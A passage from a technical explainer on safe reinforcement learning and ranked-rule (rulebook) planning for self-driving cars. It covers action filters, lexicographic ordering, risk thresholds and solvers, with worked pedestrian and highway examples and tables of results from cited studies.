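|---|---|---|---|---|
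| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

All three methods stayed under the cost limit on every task. Although LexiSafe puts safety first, it had the highest costs as well as the most reward, because it gains nothing by reducing cost further below the limit.

A separate LexiSafe experiment used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with one cost for crashes and another for speed. LexiSafe reduced whichever cost ranked first, then the other, and then raised the reward while both stayed within their limits. Because the policy could meet both limits at once, the experiment doesn't test what happens when they conflict.

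For comparison, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained policies on a weighted sum, with a speed weight of 1 and crash weights from 10 to 5,000. None of the policies reliably kept to the limits, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations. If the weight were the only problem, raising it would probably have helped, so this version of weighted training may have had other faults, and the result is only weak evidence against weights in general.

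### Blocking unsafe actions on a simulated highway

An action filter enforces the priority more directly. The policy proposes an action, and the filter either allows it or replaces it with a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for four actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down and change lane.

At each step, a safe-distance formula similar to RSS checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, both in the car's own lane and in the next one. A table then lists the permitted actions. If only the gap ahead in the car's own lane is too short, the car may slow down or change lane. If all four gaps are too short, it may only hold its speed.

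Eleven networks propose the actions. The first chooses among all four actions. If the filter rejects its choice, a network trained without that action picks from the other three, and if the filter rejects that choice too, another network picks from the last two. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by its desired speed when the relevant gaps are safe, and zero otherwise.

The table shows the share of test drives without a collision. The simple filter tries one network's actions in order of their estimated value until it finds a permitted one. In the adversarial tests, nearby vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane.

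| Situation | Plain reinforcement learning | Multiplier | Simple filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Joining | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Joining, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

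The full system also completed its task more often, taking the exit in 80% of ordinary exit drives, compared with 42% for the simple filter. On a three-lane road it averaged 7.3 m/s without a collision, but in the adversarial version it averaged 6.7 m/s and crashed in 13.4% of drives. Like RSS, the safe-distance formula can't prevent another driver from cutting in.

These were easy conditions for a highway. The car's top speed was 36 km/h, surrounding traffic started at 18 to 22 km/h, and the simulator supplied every vehicle's exact position. The 1,000 ordinary three-lane drives lasted at most 40 seconds each and covered less than 300 km in total. Driving that distance without a collision is still consistent with a true rate of about one collision per 100 km.

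### What happens without the filter

Some designers leave safety entirely to the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward has no safety term, and the policy learns only from actions the filter allows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way can perform as well as any safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter prevents every violation, blocks no more than necessary and stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

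A policy that drives safely behind a filter may not have learned to avoid danger. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that it can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal on a flat surface with obstacles. Their filter limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle:

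closing speed ≤ α × distance to the obstacle

With α at 1 per second, a robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 metres away. The researchers also trained some of the policies with a safety reward, which deducts points for proposing an action that the filter would change. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
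|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without its filter, the filter-only policy did worse than the policy trained with neither a filter nor a safety reward. This is probably because the unfiltered policy hit obstacles in training and lost points for it, while the filter prevented those collisions. Most of the learned caution seems to come from the safety reward, since adding the filter in training raised success by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The gap was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion: 91.7% for the policy trained with the filter and 87.6% for the one trained without it.

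The result comes from a very simple robot, not a car, but it matters for driving even if the filter always stays on, because a filter can't act on a pedestrian the sensors have missed. In that case, the policy alone determines how fast the car passes a row of parked vans, and a policy trained only with a filter may not have learned to slow down.

Learned filters can also make poor estimates where the car most needs them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that such a filter usually learns from cautious behaviour, but then has to judge a policy that goes to other places and takes other actions. *FAITH* keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments in its training data, so the filter continues to learn from them after the policy stops causing them.

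## Ranked rules: how a rulebook compares two drives

A strict order between safety and travel time covers only two objectives. A car on a city street has to respect dozens of rules, and nobody has settled how all of them rank. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed the rulebook, a set of rules whose ranking may leave some pairs unranked. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

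### Rules as measures of violation

In a rulebook, a rule *r* assigns each possible drive *x* a number *r*(*x*), which is 0 if the drive complies fully and grows with the seriousness of the violation. A drive here includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car's. A rule can express a law, a safety margin or a preference such as comfort.

How a rule scores violations matters most when the car has to break it. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. If the car has to exceed the limit for a moment, slowing down again doesn't improve its score, which stays at 1. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes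 as hard as it can.

A rulebook compares drives without forbidding any of them, so a planner can still use it to find the least bad option when every option breaks a rule.

### Comparing two drives

One rule may outrank another, rank equally with it, or be incomparable with it, meaning that the rulebook doesn't define their relative rank. The ranking must be a preorder, so if rule *r* ranks at least as high as *s*, and *s* at least as high as *t*, then *r* ranks at least as high as *t*.

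Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), some rule *r*′ that outranks *r* has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, *x* does better on a more important rule. It is strictly better if *y* is not also at least as good as *x*.

Censi and colleagues give an example that fits the delivery van. In the table, 1 means that the drive breaks the rule.

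| Rule | Stop behind the van | Pass within the lane | Cross the line | Cross the line by a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get stuck behind an obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep clear of obstacles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the path short | shortest | second | third | longest |

The rule against getting stuck outranks the lane and clearance rules, which both outrank path length. Every way past the van is therefore better than stopping. The shorter way across the line is better than the longer one, because they tie on everything else. But passing within the lane and crossing the line tie on the top rule, and the first is worse on clearance while the second is worse on the lane rule. That makes them incomparable, so the planner may choose either.

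If the designer then ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the line, and if lane keeping ranks higher, it stays in its lane and passes closer to the van. The planner for nuTonomy's research car did both in tests with a stationary vehicle. The example leaves out collisions and ranks getting past the van above keeping a safe clearance, so a ranking puts safety first only if the designer orders the rules that way.

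### Why preferences cannot run in a circle

If drive A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, a planner would have no best option. Censi and colleagues prove that this can't happen in a rulebook with finitely many rules.

Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C. Suppose also that the three drives don't all score the same on some rule, but tie on every rule that outranks it. A can't be worse than B on this rule, because only an advantage on a higher rule could make up for that, and they tie on all of those. B can't be worse than C for the same reason. Since the three scores aren't all equal, A must be better than C on this rule.

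A may be worse than C on some other rule, but there is always a higher-ranked rule of the kind just described, on which A is better. So A is at least as good as C, and C can't be strictly better than A.

### Adding priorities to a regulator's rulebook

Censi and colleagues wanted regulators to set the most important priorities after public debate and manufacturers to fill in the rest. They allow three changes to an existing rulebook:

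- ranking two rules that it left incomparable;
- merging rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding them together with positive weights;
- adding a new rule below all the others.

They prove that each change preserves every strict preference. If the regulator's rulebook makes drive A better than drive B, the manufacturer's does too.

New rules have to go below the existing ones to preserve how the rulebook already ranks drives. Suppose the regulator's only rule concerns distance from cyclists. Drive A leaves more room than drive B, but B is quicker. If the manufacturer places a travel-time rule above the regulator's, B becomes the better drive. If it leaves the two rules incomparable, neither drive is better. If it places the travel-time rule below the regulator's, A remains better, and travel time decides only between drives that tie on distance.

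Konstantin Slutsky, one of the inventors of rulebooks, gives another example in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. A law might rank avoiding harm to people and property first without specifying whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. Each manufacturer could then choose how to rank those two, as long as both stayed below avoiding harm.

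### Weighted sums and strict rankings as special cases

If every rule has equal rank and the designer merges them with weights, the rulebook becomes the weighted sum described earlier. The weights let a drive make up for harder braking by saving ten seconds of travel time. If the rules have equal rank but are not merged, one drive is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every rule, so a gain on one rule cannot offset a loss on another.

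If every rule has its own rank, the rulebook becomes a lexicographic order. A weighted sum can sometimes reproduce that order. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, scores violations by powers of two. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the score than breaking the other three together. This works because the score depends only on whether a drive breaks each rule, not how badly.

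When violations vary in size, the shape of the penalty matters. Suppose each km/h above the speed limit saves 2 seconds on a trip. If the penalty is *w* seconds for each km/h of excess, the car obeys the limit as soon as *w* exceeds 2. If the penalty is *w* times the square of the excess, the car minimises

−2*x* + *wx*²

where *x* is the excess, and the best choice is to speed by 1/*w* km/h. A larger weight reduces the speeding but never ends it. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove general versions of both results for convex problems, in which a mixture of two workable plans is also workable and never costs more than the average of the two. In simulated driving with a 25-rule rulebook, they found no single set of weights that reproduced the ranking throughout an episode. A set that was right at one moment had typically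 stopped being right by the next planning step.

### Risk measures and thresholds

The original rulebook compares drives after the event, when everyone's movements are known. A planner has to choose before it knows whether a pedestrian will step out. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure ρ, such as the expected value or CVaR, and a threshold γ:

excess risk = max(ρ(violation) − γ, 0)

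The violation is now uncertain, and its probabilities may depend on what the car does. All trajectories at or below the threshold tie on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them.

A designer might prefer to ignore small differences in risk instead, but then preferences could run in a circle. Suppose the planner treats two collision risks as equal when they differ by less than one in a million, and then compares travel times:

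| Trip | Collision risk | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 minutes |
| B | 0.6 in a million | 11 minutes |
| C | 1.2 in a million | 10 minutes |

B beats A on time, C beats B on time, and A beats C on safety. A fixed threshold avoids this cycle because each trajectory's score doesn't depend on which trajectory it is compared with. The risk above the threshold is then an ordinary rule, and the proof above still applies.

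A cap on collision probability is also a special case, with two ranks. The first rank holds the collision rule, which uses value at risk with a threshold of zero, and the second holds everything else.

### Passing a group of pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road. A group of people is walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car can hold its speed, brake gently at 1 m/s², stop hard at 4.5 m/s², or hold its speed and move 1 metre out of its lane. Slowing down may make someone think the car is giving way. The table shows when a pedestrian enters the road.

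| Pedestrians' behaviour | Probability | Hold speed | Brake gently | Stop hard | Move over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the road | 98% | no | no | no | no |
| Someone enters whatever the car does | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.9% | no | yes | yes | no |
| Someone crosses if it brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 1% | no | no | yes | no |
| Total chance that someone enters | | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |

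The rulebook has four rules. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians outranks lane keeping, which outranks both traffic flow and comfort. The rulebook doesn't rank traffic flow and comfort against each other. The collision rule scores the square of the impact speed, and the flow rule scores the gap between the speed limit and the car's lowest speed.

| Violation | Hold speed | Brake gently | Stop hard | Move over |
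|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, if someone enters | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic flow | 0 | 1.77 | 15 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0 | 12.25 | 0 |

Braking gently lowers the impact speed only to 13.2 m/s, because the pedestrians are so close, but it makes someone ten times as likely to enter the road. The expected violations are:

hold speed: 0.001 × 225 = 0.225

brake gently: 0.010 × 175 = 1.75

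Braking gently therefore has an expected violation almost eight times that of holding speed. But if slowing did not make people more likely to cross, its expected violation would be 0.175, lower than for holding speed. The two would be equal if slowing raised the chance of someone crossing from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

Which option wins depends on the risk measure and threshold for the collision rule. In the next table, the lane-keeping threshold is below 1 metre, and the flow and comfort thresholds are zero.

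| Risk measure | Risk, hold speed | Risk, brake gently | Hold speed wins at thresholds of | Brake gently wins at | Stop hard wins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | 0.225 or more | never | below 0.225 |
| Value at risk at 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 or more | never | never |
| CVaR at 1% | 22.5 | 175 | 22.5 or more | never | below 22.5 |
| Value at risk or CVaR at 0.05% | 225 | 175 | 225 or more | 175 to just under 225 | below 175 |
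| Worst case | 225 | 175 | 225 or more | 175 to just under 225 | below 175 |

Holding speed and braking gently are the only two options that can hit someone. Holding speed wins whenever its collision risk is within the threshold, because it breaks no other rule. If its risk is over the threshold but that of braking gently is not, braking gently wins, because it beats stopping hard on flow and comfort and beats moving over on lane keeping. If both are over the threshold, stopping hard beats moving over because it keeps the car in its lane.

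If the lane-keeping threshold is 1 metre or more, moving over breaks no rule. It then wins wherever braking gently or stopping hard would otherwise have won, and ties with holding speed elsewhere.

CVaR at 1% never favours braking gently. The worst 1% of cases includes every collision that braking gently causes, but for holding speed it includes nine safe passes for each collision, which lowers the average. Braking gently has the lower CVaR only if the fraction of worst cases being averaged is below about 0.13%.

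If the rules allow no collision risk (the worst case with a threshold of zero) and no departure from the lane, the car makes a full stop for people walking on the pavement, even when there is a 98% probability that they don't intend to cross. On a busy street, it would have to stop repeatedly.

Even this stop may not be safe, because a car braking from 15 m/s at 4.5 m/s² needs exactly 25 metres to stop. If the car took half a second to respond, it would reach the pedestrian at 8.2 m/s, or 30 km/h, and the violation would be 67.5. A hard stop also raises the chance of someone entering to 2%, so the expected violation would be 1.35, six times as high as for holding speed. The violation for moving over is zero only if the opposite lane is empty. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla, swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, collided with an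 oncoming car.

### Whether ranking removes the trade-off

In Iowa State University's article, Wongpiromsarn criticises weighted sums for treating safety as one more factor to trade away, and argues that "safety shouldn't be balanced against other goals". Ranking achieves part of this, because once a trajectory exceeds the collision threshold, no time saved or comfort gained can make up for the excess as long as a safer option exists.

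Below the threshold, however, the planner gives safety no weight. Suppose the threshold is a collision risk of one in a million. The planner would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 in a million to save a tenth of a second, but would not raise it from 1.0 to 1.1 in a million to save ten minutes. The first choice implies that avoiding a crash is worth less than 125,000 seconds of travel time, or about 35 hours, while the second implies that it is worth more than 6 billion seconds, or about 190 years. There is still an implied exchange rate between time and safety, but it jumps from zero to infinity at the threshold.

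The jump also makes decisions sensitive to small errors. In the pedestrian example, with the expected value and a threshold of 0.225, the car holds its speed if the estimated chance of someone entering is 0.1% but stops hard if it is 0.11%. A weighted sum can switch just as abruptly, but only where the two options score equally, so a small error there leads to a choice that scores only slightly worse on that sum.

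A limit of 0.225 on the expected violation is more lenient than it looks, because it permits a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian at 54 km/h each time the car passes such a group. Wongpiromsarn chose the numbers for illustration, and a real limit would have to be far lower.

The thresholds also matter more than the ranks in this example, since changing them can make any of the four options win under the same ranking. This weakens the assurance that a manufacturer can't contradict the regulator, because Censi and colleagues' proof covers new priorities, mergers and additions at the bottom, but not new thresholds. Stopping hard is better than holding speed when the threshold on the expected collision violation is zero, but worse when it is 0.225. A regulator that fixed the ranking and let manufacturers set the thresholds would therefore have little control over which option a car chose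 on this street.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives thresholds for a more realistic case, a simulated highway merge between two vehicles. Avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by not making the driver behind brake hard, keeping a three-second gap to each vehicle, and comfort. The gap rule tolerates an average shortfall of 2 seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so the gap in those cases can average as little as one second.

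The collision rule, which ranks above all the others in the same simulation, measures how far the outlines of two vehicles overlap. It allows an average overlap of 1.5 centimetres across the worst ten of 200 simulated cases (5%). The rule therefore permits some collisions, although the 1.5 centimetres may be only a numerical tolerance. A merge would satisfy it even if the car overlapped another vehicle by 15 centimetres in one case, provided it touched nothing in the other 199.

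### Judgement in the measures and the ties

The way a rule measures violations can also decide which drive ranks higher. Suppose one drive passes a single car 0.5 metres too close, and another passes three cars, each 0.3 metres too close. The second drive is better if the rule scores the largest violation (0.3 against 0.5 metres), but the first is better if it scores the total (0.5 against 0.9 metres).

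In the pedestrian example, braking gently lowers the collision score by 22%, because the rule uses squared speed. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, the same drop in speed would roughly halve the pedestrian's risk of death, from about 15% to 8%. A rule that scored risk of death would therefore reward gentle braking more, but gentle braking would still be worse on average because ten times as many people would enter the road.

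Splitting a rule in two can also change the outcome. Censi and colleagues tested their planner with two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to avoid hitting one of them. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. They then split the rule and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed. Whether avoiding blame should outrank reducing the impact is an ethical question that people must settle when they rank the rules.

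Weights return when rules have equal rank. In the highway merge, acceleration and sharp steering are tied, and the planner adds them together with a weight of 1. For the gaps in front and behind, it uses the larger shortfall instead. Censi and colleagues' proof doesn't cover combining rules that way, because it can hide an improvement. A merge with shortfalls of 2 seconds in front and 1 behind gets the same score as one with 2 in front and none behind, although the second is better.

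People also don't agree on a single ranking that a designer could copy. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between pairs of drives in 92 traffic scenarios. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues tested a rulebook on these choices. Because 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they ranked groups of rules instead, with immediate safety first. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference in about 81% of comparisons, which is good given that the median participant agreed with the majority in only about 84%.

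When Chang, Beyazit and colleagues chose a separate order for each scenario, agreement rose to 86%. They seem to have scored each order on the same preferences they used to choose it, so part of the gain was automatic. But a fixed order can fail. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the default rulebook ranked swerving away to gain clearance above keeping a predictable course, and most people preferred the opposite. The test also left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so it doesn't show how people rank speed against safety.

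### What an inspector can check

The stronger case for ranking is that it makes these judgements visible. A threshold has the same units as its rule, so a regulator can ask whether a one-second gap is acceptable without knowing the other thresholds. A weight of 5 on time to collision is harder to assess alone, because its meaning depends on every other weight and on the scale of each term.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with their levels and thresholds. For example, a car breaks the vehicle-collision rule by coming within half a metre of another vehicle, a distance that the designer can scale. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no drive can break, and two other rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded human drive rather than safety or legality.

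With a rulebook, an inspector can also look for a specific reason behind each decision. Wongpiromsarn proves that if the chosen trajectory has a higher excess risk on one rule than an alternative does, then in at least some possible outcomes the alternative does worse on another rule that isn't lower in rank. For example, a car that brakes gently instead of holding speed does worse on traffic flow, and the justification is that it would be moving more slowly if it hit someone who stepped out.

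A rulebook's reason for preferring one drive can be less stable than the preference itself. When Chang, Beyazit and colleagues changed how their rulebook decides whether another vehicle is in front of the car or beside it, the preferred drive changed in only 23 comparisons, but the deciding rule changed in 251. The ranking also doesn't show whether the probabilities are right. An inspector who confirmed that the car followed its rulebook past the pedestrians would still need separate evidence that only 0.9% of such groups include someone who will cross when a car slows down.

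## Computing a trajectory that respects the ranking

A rulebook, which ranks driving rules by importance, determines which of two trajectories is better. A planner with a short list of candidates can compare them all and choose the best. But the list may not include the best possible trajectory, because a car can steer and brake in endlessly many ways. A car that replans ten times a second has little time to search them.

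### One rule at a time

The direct method, known as preemptive or sequential lexicographic optimisation, solves one problem per rule. If *r*₁ measures violations of the most important rule, *r*₂ of the next and so on, the planner:

1. finds the lowest possible value of *r*₁ and calls it *r*₁\*;
2. finds the lowest value of *r*₂ among trajectories with *r*₁ = *r*₁\*, and calls it *r*₂\*;
3. continues down the list, keeping every earlier value fixed.

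If the planner solves each problem perfectly, the result is the best trajectory under the ranking, but this is slow in practice. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. It took 4.9 seconds per plan on average, while their own method, which solves a single problem, took 0.38 seconds.

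The direct method also found no plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. This is partly because its solver generates random trajectories and discards any that miss the values fixed in earlier steps, so later steps may have none left. A different solver might fail less often. When the direct method did find a plan, it was nearly as good as the faster method's.

A further weakness is that the direct method can commit early to a poor solution. Most solvers improve a starting trajectory in small steps, and the first problem ignores every rule but the top one. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Descent*, use a small example with two numbers, *x* and *y*:

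*r*₁ = (*y*² − 1)²

*r*₂ = (*x* − 1)² + (*y* − 2)²

The top rule is satisfied at both *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. The second rule's lowest violation is 1 at *y* = 1 and 9 at *y* = −1, so *y* = 1 is better. But a solver that starts at *y* = −1.5 and moves downhill on *r*₁ stops at −1. To reach 1, it would have to pass through values that break the top rule, which the second step forbids. On a road, the planner might similarly settle on stopping behind a queue and never find the lane change that would better satisfy the lower rules.

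### Lexicographic descent

Penlington and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the rules in one weighted sum and changing the weights during the search. With five rules, the solver minimises

*r*₁ + *r*₂/λ + *r*₃/λ² + *r*₄/λ³ + *r*₅/λ⁴

The method takes one small step downhill, raises λ slightly and repeats. At first every rule influences the direction of the step, but the higher-ranked rules have more influence as λ grows. In the limit, the sum orders any two trajectories the same way the ranking does.

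How fast λ should rise depends on the problem. In the small example, the researchers tried 10,000 random starting points and three ways of raising λ. The solver reached the best point from 2.5% of the starts with λ = 1.1^*k*, where *k* is the number of steps taken so far, from 73.5% with λ = 1 + 0.1*k*, and from all of them with λ = (*k* + 1)^(1/4). If λ rises too fast, the second rule loses its influence before it can move the solver to the better side.

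Penlington and colleagues prove that, for smooth rules, the search approaches points where no small change reduces violation of the top-ranked rule. The direct method has the same guarantee. The proof doesn't show that the lower-ranked rules are satisfied as well as they could be.

If λ grows slowly, the ranking is also only weakly enforced when the search stops. The driving tests used λ = (*k* + 1)^(1/8) and 480 steps per plan, so λ finished at about 2.2. The top rule then weighed about 22 times as much as the bottom one, so a large enough gain on a lower rule could still outweigh a loss on a higher one.

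Those tests used recorded Waymo traffic, in which the other vehicles did not react to the car. The rules, in order, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and lane keeping. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. The direct method had higher average violations on all five rules because of a few bad scenarios, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

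The researchers also built 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle leaves the free left lane, cuts in ahead of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. Arriving on time outranks lane keeping, so the car should move left. It moved left in 14 variants with lexicographic descent and in none with the direct method.

Lexicographic descent gave the better result under the ranking in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In one of the other two, the car briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other, a vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder. Across all 15, however, lexicographic descent did worse on the top-ranked rule, collision, with an average violation of 0.0038 compared with 0.00006 for the direct method. That rule also covers clearance, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean a crash.

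### Spacing the weights

As with the powers of two in *ScenicRules*, fixed weights can reproduce a ranking exactly if every rule is simply passed or failed. Suppose a trajectory earns *w*₁ points for avoiding collisions, *w*₂ for staying in its lane and *w*₃ for comfort. The hardest case for the collision rule is a trajectory that passes only that rule against one that passes both of the others. The weights therefore need to satisfy:

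*w*₁ > *w*₂ + *w*₃

*w*₂ > *w*₃ > 0

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 do this. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, call such a formula a rank-preserving reward. They use powers of a number *a* slightly above 2, which leaves room for a tie-breaker:

reward = Σ *a*^(*N* − *i* + 1) × pass*ᵢ* + average of all ρ*ᵢ*

*N* is the number of rules, and pass*ᵢ* is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule *i* and 0 if not. The margin ρ*ᵢ* is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative when it breaks it, and always lies between −*a*/2 and *a*/2. With three rules and *a* = 2.01, the first part of the reward is:

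| Rules passed | Points |
|---|---|
| all three | 14.17 |
| collision, lane | 12.16 |
| collision, comfort | 10.13 |
| collision only | 8.12 |
| lane, comfort | 6.05 |
| lane only | 4.04 |
| comfort only | 2.01 |
| none | 0 |

Neighbouring totals differ by at least 2.01, and the average margin lies between −1.005 and 1.005. Adding the margin therefore can't reverse the order of the totals. It only ranks trajectories that pass the same rules.

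The method fails when the size of a violation matters. Suppose the car must choose between a light collision while crossing the lane line, with margins of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and a severe collision inside its lane, with margins of −1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first scores 1.98 and the second 5.78. Both violate the collision rule, so the lane rule determines the choice, and the planner picks the severe collision.

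Weighting the violations by size requires much wider spacing. If each violation can range from 0 to 10 and a difference of 0.01 has to count, the conditions become

0.01*w*₂ > 10*w*₃

0.01*w*₁ > 10*w*₂ + 10*w*₃

With *w*₃ at 1, *w*₂ must exceed 1,000 and *w*₁ must exceed a million.

Veer and colleagues also have to smooth the jump between pass and fail so that a standard gradient-based solver can handle it, and this brings back some trading between rules near the limit. With the steepness they use to illustrate the formula, a trajectory that passes the collision rule by 0.01 earns only 1.2 points more than one that fails it by 0.01. Passing the lane rule is worth up to 4 points, so the planner may narrowly break the top-ranked collision rule to satisfy the second-ranked lane rule.

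Their planner first generates 7,776 rough trajectories by combining hard acceleration or braking with one of three steering angles in each of five successive intervals. It then picks the trajectory with the highest reward and refines it using the smoothed formula. This replaces a search through every combination of passed and failed rules, which would mean 4,096 combinations for 12 rules. In a highway simulator, the planner produced 7 to 10 plans a second. The test assumed that it knew where everyone else would go.

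### Graded violations and temporal logic

Halder and colleagues keep spaced weights but sort each violation into one of a fixed number of levels. They write rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually make progress". Each statement has a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it.

In their example a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The collision rule has one level of violation, progress has six and lane keeping has three, apart from zero. Written in binary, these need one, three and two digits. Placing the digits side by side gives

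score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without fully returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass slightly farther along, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keep to the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Progress and lane violations add up to at most 27, so they never outweigh a collision. The full test had two pass-or-fail rules and ten rules with 31 levels each. Representing these rules takes 52 binary digits and gives the top rule a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁵, which a computer handles easily.

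Sorting into levels can reverse the original order. The trajectory that scores 7 makes slightly more progress than the one that scores 6, and progress outranks lane keeping. But both fall in the same progress level, so they are ranked by lane keeping. A designer may want this, since a negligible gain in progress shouldn't override every rule ranked below progress. However, two nearly identical violations still count as different if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

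The choice of trajectory also depends on how each violation is measured. Measuring only the largest deviation can't distinguish between two trajectories that cross the lane line equally far, even if only one returns. Measuring only the duration did worse; in one simulated drive, the car left the road and never came back. Halder and colleagues combine distance and duration, so each rule needs a weight to balance the two.

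The solver tries about 11,000 random trajectories in 20 rounds, concentrating increasingly on the better ones. In a difficult intersection scene, it moved the car aside for an ambulance, returned to the lane, and then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The strongest rival solver found a better plan in 26% of the 1,750 scenarios.

Halder and colleagues intend this planner for situations where an ordinary planner can't satisfy every rule. Because its manoeuvre breaks a rule by design, they recommend that a remote operator or an automatic check approve it. Without approval, the car would carry out an emergency manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

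### Tiered slacks

A slack variable measures how far a plan exceeds a soft limit. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* presents W-SQP, a planner developed mainly at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. At each of the 30 time steps in a three-second plan, all the rules in a tier share one slack, and the planner pays

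10⁸*s*₁² + 10⁵*s*₂² + 10²*s*₃² + *s*₄²

The developers say this favours the ranking but does not guarantee that the trajectory respects it. For example, coming 10 centimetres too close to the road edge, a safety violation, gets the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 3.2 m/s (11 km/h). These penalties are squared, like the speeding penalty described earlier, so very small violations are barely penalised. The developers accepted this because squaring made the solver much more reliable.

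Sharing a slack also means that the planner compares shortfalls measured in different units. The safe distance between the centres of two vehicles is 3 metres, but the planner measures shortfalls from it in squared metres. If the distance falls to 2.9 metres, the slack is 9 − 8.41 = 0.59. At that time step the car may then also come up to 0.59 metres too close to the road edge without increasing the penalty, because the planner penalises only the largest number in the tier.

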